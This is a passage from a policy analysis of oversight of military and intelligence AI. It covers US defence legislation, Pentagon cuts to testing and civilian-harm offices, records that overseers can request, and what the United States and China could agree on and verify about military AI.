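The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, includes that year's intelligence authorisation act. The intelligence act requires agencies to track how well their AI performs. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the director names, must set testing standards, proportionate to risk, for common tasks such as translation and object detection.

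A Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, however, wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their release. The Pentagon could therefore field and retire several generations of models before it completes the first assessments.

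A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year. MSS, with over 100,000, qualifies. A tool that only 40 targeting specialists use would not, although its errors could do far more harm than those of an office chatbot.

The act also required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April to plan for more advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no budget or staff of its own. Another provision requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days after waiving Directive 3000.09 and to give its reasons.

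Congress may add more oversight. The House passed its defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would create a programme to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* says it would also speed up security approval and deployment of AI models. Neither provision was law by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

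### Changes to offices and disclosure since 2025

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of 268 major weapons systems. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support. They argue that the office will now struggle to check whether the armed services and their suppliers test properly. In his May 2025 order, Hegseth said the work he was cutting was redundant and not required by law, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

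The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence helps the military learn from strikes that harm civilians. Congress wrote the center into law in 2022, so a defence secretary cannot lawfully abolish it without Congress. American newspapers reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon planned to close it. Toh and Ayoub report that the administration has curtailed the Pentagon's work to reduce civilian harm, but it is unclear how much of the center still operates. Its staff would be well suited to examine why a school stayed on a target list for ten years.

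Security approvals are becoming easier to share. ODNI's modernisation effort includes a common store of authorisations, which should let one agency reuse another's. The Senate committee's defence bill would make the approval process more uniform across the armed services, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. These changes may weaken oversight only slightly, because security approvals were never a good test of accuracy. They become dangerous if an agency skips testing a system on its own work because another agency has approved it.

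Less information is now public. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine is unclassified, but the only public edition dates from 2018. The new version describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

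In September Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language, and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). The new name does not change existing AI regulations. In November Vincent found that the office's redesigned website listed only its head and his deputy, though earlier versions had named other officials. An anonymous source said that the colonel who directed the MSS programme had left that post and that several other senior jobs were empty. If that is right, a congressional committee may not know whom to ask about MSS.

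### Did competition cause these changes?

Abou-Elias and Hartung argue that the drive to apply AI as fast as possible led to the Pentagon's campaign against oversight. Officials' explanations support this for some changes to oversight but not others.

| Change | Did officials cite rivals? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller testing office | Not as the main reason | Cost-cutting and a general wish for faster purchases |
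| Less work on civilian harm | No clear sign | Leaders' emphasis on lethality, and a change of party |
| Waivers and faster approvals, January 2026 | Yes | Real delays, and suppliers' interest in quicker sales |
| Rescission of NSM-25 | Yes | A change of party, and the dispute with Anthropic |
| New targeting doctrine | Yes | A revision already under way, and experience of war |
| Fewer names on the website | For the new name, but not for the missing names | Empty posts, or a wish to avoid questions |

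Competition with China alone cannot explain why the rules grew until January 2025 and then shrank, because it was present throughout. It helped to launch Project Maven in 2017 and continued while two administrations wrote the ethical principles, NSM-25 and ICD 505. The presidency changed hands in January 2025. Within days Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, and in February Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, though neither step was about AI.

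Supporters of the claim can reply that competitive pressure grew, since DeepSeek released its R1 model in the same month and American models were improving quickly. That might explain a new urgency about AI, but it poorly explains the cuts to the testing office. Hegseth cut that office eight months before he issued his AI strategy, and many of the systems it oversees are ordinary weapons.

The evidence that competition has affected oversight is strongest for the targeting doctrine. The doctrine states that the speed of future warfare and "our adversaries' own advances in AI" may require completely autonomous systems. The Joint Staff, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames. The war with Iran therefore probably did not start the revision, but it may have made it seem more urgent.

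Competition's effect on oversight is hard to separate from suppliers' interests, because suppliers also cite rivals when they argue for lighter rules. Shyam Sankar of Palantir has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for what he sees as the West's failure to deter China. He may well believe this, but his company would also gain from lighter rules. Contracts were already moving toward less oversight. Toh and Ayoub cite government auditors who found that spending on "other transactions", flexible agreements that escape many oversight requirements, rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

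Competition therefore looks like a real cause of the push for faster approval and of the new doctrine, and at most a minor cause of the cuts to testing and civilian protection. It also makes such changes easier to defend. An official who cuts a testing budget to save money can say that the country must not delay, and few politicians want to argue for a policy that might leave it behind China.

### Where adoption has brought more scrutiny

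Rivalry can also lead to more checks. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the new planning committee and suggested that it look at competition with China. Congress also scrutinized DeepSeek's app because it came from a rival country, and in the 2026 act ordered its removal from national security systems, with exceptions for research and security needs.

Wider use has also prompted new rules. The Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The targeting doctrine that makes more autonomy possible also contains more material on reducing civilian harm. The dispute with Anthropic drew public attention to Directive 3000.09 and put details of how Claude works on classified networks into court records.

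Some of the scrutiny comes from disagreements that have little to do with AI. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power after disputes over the Iran war and the firing of military leaders. The Senate's version would restrict some officials' travel until they meet specified objectives. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts.

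### Britain, the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a detector built for an army comes under the act if border police start using it. EU treaties leave national security to member states, so oversight of military and intelligence uses depends on each country's own institutions. In Germany, for example, the Independent Control Council reviews surveillance by the foreign intelligence service. The European Court of Human Rights can also hear complaints, and in 2021 it found serious faults in Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk.

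Britain has stronger outside review of intelligence collection than of analysis. Judicial commissioners must approve the most intrusive warrants, inspectors visit the agencies, a tribunal hears complaints, and a parliamentary committee questions the agencies' leaders. These bodies mainly examine whether an agency may collect and use data, not whether an LLM summarises it correctly. For the armed forces, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive requires teams to manage the ethical risks of AI and name accountable officials, but the ministry largely checks its own compliance.

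In 2024 Britain relaxed a rule on intelligence agencies' use of large datasets, partly because of AI. The agencies had argued that strict controls hindered their work with machine learning, even when the data were already public. Parliament created a lighter process for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. This gave the agencies faster access while keeping some independent review by judicial commissioners.

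China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which has its own auditors and discipline inspectors. No independent court, opposition party or free press can demand the military's records. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they would not apply to a model the PLA uses internally. Chinese specialists have criticised the country's testing standards, which suggests that many in the field are not satisfied, though the PLA may test its systems carefully in secret.

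### Records an overseer should request

An inspector general or a legislative committee can learn more from five ordinary records than from a general briefing.

| Record | What to ask for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of uses | Every system, with its purpose, version, users and waivers, including systems with few users | Uses that no one has tested |
| Test results | Precision and recall for each setting, the test data and the date | Weak results that an average hides |
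| Error logs | Inputs, outputs, the person who approved each case and the time taken | How a particular mistake happened |
| Override rates | The share of outputs that reviewers rejected, with an independent check of those they approved | Whether review catches errors |
| Incident reports | Harm and near misses, who noticed them and what changed afterwards | Faults that keep recurring |

Intelligence agencies should already have some of this, because ICD 505 requires audits, a model registry and procedures for reporting misuse. An overseer who asks for those documents by name is less likely to get a vague answer. For systems that came from a supplier, the overseer should also ask for the supplier's records, since the Pentagon may not hold them.

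Override rates need the most care, because a supplier may present a low rate as proof that the software is accurate when reviewers may be missing errors. Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. Independent analysts then recheck a random 200 of the 980 approved recommendations for the overseer and find 10 errors, or 5%. That suggests about 49 errors among all 980, although with a sample this size anything from 24 to 88 is plausible. Even if all 20 rejections were correct, the reviewers caught only about 29% of the errors (20 of 69).

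Incident reports should include near misses. The public learned of the false report about a Chinese ship from unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, not from a published Pentagon account. A year without reported incidents does not prove that a system processing millions of pages a day is safe, because staff may not recognise an AI error or may fear blame for reporting it. Legislators can read the details in a classified setting, and the agency can still publish the number of incidents, their general type and how many it has fixed.

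## What rival states can agree and verify

An American inspector general can demand logs from the Pentagon but not from the People's Liberation Army. An agreement between rivals therefore has to rely on what each side can observe of the other, or consist of measures worth taking whatever the other side does.

### Why software is harder to limit than missiles

New START, a treaty that expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. While both countries carried it out, each monitored the other's silos by satellite, every missile had an identifying number, and each side could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid the design, so they could check the limit without learning how the weapons worked.

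Inspectors would have much more trouble with analysis software, which takes up no visible space. Suppose a treaty bans a program, a state secretly runs it in 10 of its 500 headquarters, and inspectors visit 18 headquarters at random. They have about a 31% chance of visiting at least one of the ten, and even then, staff could delete the program while the inspectors were still at the gate.

The software also has civilian uses. An LLM that summarises intercepted messages can summarise insurance claims, and a detector that finds warships can find fishing boats. States are therefore unlikely to ban the technology, and verifying a ban on military use would require knowing what each user does with it.

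Updates also make verification difficult. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint would prove that the approved version was on the computer on the day of the inspection, but not that it stayed there. An engineer can also turn a search tool into one that proposes targets by connecting its LLM to a new database and rewriting its instructions, without changing the model's file.

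Inspectors would need to read the software's inputs and outputs to find out what it does. No intelligence agency would agree to that. In the launcher case, for example, inspectors from the hostile state would find reports from a source in their own defence ministry.

### What existing agreements cover

The best-known negotiations concern autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, and that any one state can block a decision. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), about 100 countries wanted rules for weapons with little or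 no human oversight. Such rules might not cover software that only proposes targets, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also leaves out.

Several broader agreements do reach analysis, or at least its use in nuclear decisions. None of them is legally binding.

| Agreement | Support | Notable absences or opponents | Bearing on analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nearly 60 states | China, Russia, India | Covers decision support and the combining of intelligence data |
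| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia | General call for responsible use |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | 61 states, including the United States | China, Russia | Human involvement in informing nuclear decisions as well as carrying them out |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | All other nuclear powers | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
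| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against | United States, Russia and Israel against | Further informal talks in Geneva |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | United States, Russia, Britain and France against | Human control of nuclear command systems |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | United States, China | Principles for responsible use |

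Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of conferences that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States and China both endorsed the first one, but support from the major powers has weakened since then.

The political declaration offers the most on analysis. States that endorse it say they will test military AI for well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train staff to resist automation bias. It has no inspections or penalties. Because it deals with military AI, it probably does not cover a civilian agency such as the CIA.

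The voting figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one a year earlier. China did not vote against either resolution. The United States, Britain and France had all promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so their votes against the resolution on nuclear command don't prove that they want machines to launch missiles.

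In November 2026, a UN committee passed a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the resolution expressly excludes military use (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026).

In mid-2026 the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI that the United States and China had reached. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the analysis that comes before it. A president could make that decision in person after reading a false warning that software had produced and nobody had checked. The Seoul wording is better on this point because it includes actions that inform the decision, but China did not endorse it.

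### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the meeting focused on military uses but was a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The Geneva channel lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office.

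Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. However, the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and says the next exchange will take place "by" November, while China's State Council calls it an "AI" dialogue and says "in" November. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported.

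Accounts also differ on whether the dialogue had already begun. China's commerce ministry said Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had held the first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* called the November talks the first. The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits the ministry's account better.

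A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said that the United States and China had confirmed 27 November for the next session of their AI talks. It is unclear whether the session took place. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

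Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Frudd's Epoch Times report, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026), adds that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement.

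Bessent's two phrases would also produce very different rules. If people must take part in every military decision that involves AI, someone would have to check each target that software proposes. If the rule applies only to launching a major operation, a general could approve a war and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not said which operations count as major, how much human participation would be enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. Human commanders approved the strike on the school in Minab, so even the stricter rule would not have prevented it.

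Finance and trade officials lead the new dialogue, so it may be a poor place to discuss targeting software. The two armed forces have their own channels. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Its account of the agendas does not mention AI, but these officers would handle a crisis started by a false machine warning.

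### What each measure costs, and how cheating would show

| Measure | What a state gives up | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Some secrecy and pride | The rival discovers an incident that it should have heard about |
| Human confirmation of machine warnings | A few minutes in a crisis | It probably wouldn't, unless insiders talked |
| Exchange of test methods | Knowledge that could help the rival improve its systems | The methods don't work when the other side tries them |
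| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Automatic retaliation if an attack kills the leaders | It probably wouldn't before a war |
| Minimum review time for each target | Speed against moving targets | Only in review logs, which contain secret intelligence |
| Ban on AI-made target lists | Much of the labour the software saves | Hardly ever, since the finished list can look the same |
| Cap on computing power | Growth in civilian AI as well | Satellites might spot a large undeclared data centre |

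The measures in the top four rows need little verification, either because a state gains little by breaking them or because the other side can judge the result for itself. The bottom three would need inspectors inside a rival's headquarters and data centres. Of these, a computing cap is the easiest to check, but it would not cover most analysis software, which can run on a few servers.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for an AI incident channel between the US and China, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that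 shuts down a hospital.

A mistaken intelligence report would not clearly fit either description. The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship, for example, did no damage, and Washington would have been reluctant to tell Beijing about it. But if US forces had boarded the ship, quickly admitting that software had contributed to the mistake might have kept China from treating the boarding as a deliberate provocation. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy similarly worry that a distrustful rival could easily mistake a cyber incident for intentional escalation.

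A notice also has to reach the people monitoring for attacks. In January 1995, Norway told Russia that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if its notices stopped at a finance ministry.

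States that exchange test methods can check what they receive. If Chinese engineers describe a way to measure how often an LLM invents sources, American engineers can try it on their own models that week. Neither side has to reveal its scores. The two countries would need to be more careful with tests of image detectors, because a method that exposes false alarms also helps a rival build a better targeting system.

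Rival states could also rehearse a crisis together using invented files. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. In an exercise, officers on each side could receive a false warning from an imaginary system, decide what to ask the other side, and time the reply. They could try this in informal talks, such as the dialogue on AI in national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run for seven years. One participant, interviewed by Brookings (2026), said the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

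### Do such agreements bind only the scrupulous?

Sceptics of verification have a strong historical example in the Soviet biological weapons programme, whose factories were harder to hide than software would be. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded the programme. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after scientists began to defect in 1989.

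Violations are also more likely to be exposed in the United States than in China. If an American commander let software approve strikes, an officer might tell a journalist or a senator, while a PLA officer who disclosed such a thing would risk prison. A written promise alone would therefore restrain the United States more than China. Even when both sides are honest, a communication channel can fail when it is most needed. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

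Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks competition limits what the talks can achieve, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He told a panel that the relationship might not support much more than September's limited results. He still saw some value in talks that help each government understand the risks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues from the Chinese side that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition.

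The best reply to the sceptics is that a state can benefit from some measures even if its rival ignores them. Take two states that each have the warning system described earlier, with about 3.65 false alarms a year, or 7.3 between them. Suppose that staff with separate sensors can catch 95% of false alarms:

- If neither state has staff confirm warnings, leaders receive 7.3 false alarms a year.
- If only one does, they receive about 3.8.
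- If both do, they receive about 0.4.

A state that acts alone therefore gets the half of the possible reduction that it can control. If confirmation takes three minutes, leaders who had 25 minutes to decide still have 22. This assumes the staff hardly ever dismiss a real attack, which the state should test before relying on them.

The same reply works for testing and, in most circumstances, for keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, but not for a ban on AI-made target lists. If only one state kept to the ban, it might find fewer of its rival's launchers while the rival went on finding that state's launchers. As in the two-state game, a state's choice would therefore depend on how likely it thought its rival was to cheat.

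Sceptics can also point out that a weak agreement may do harm if officials trust it. An American planner who assumed that Chinese officers check every machine warning might move bombers closer to China than he otherwise would. Until there is a way to verify that they do, he should plan as if a machine's false alarm could reach China's leaders unexamined.
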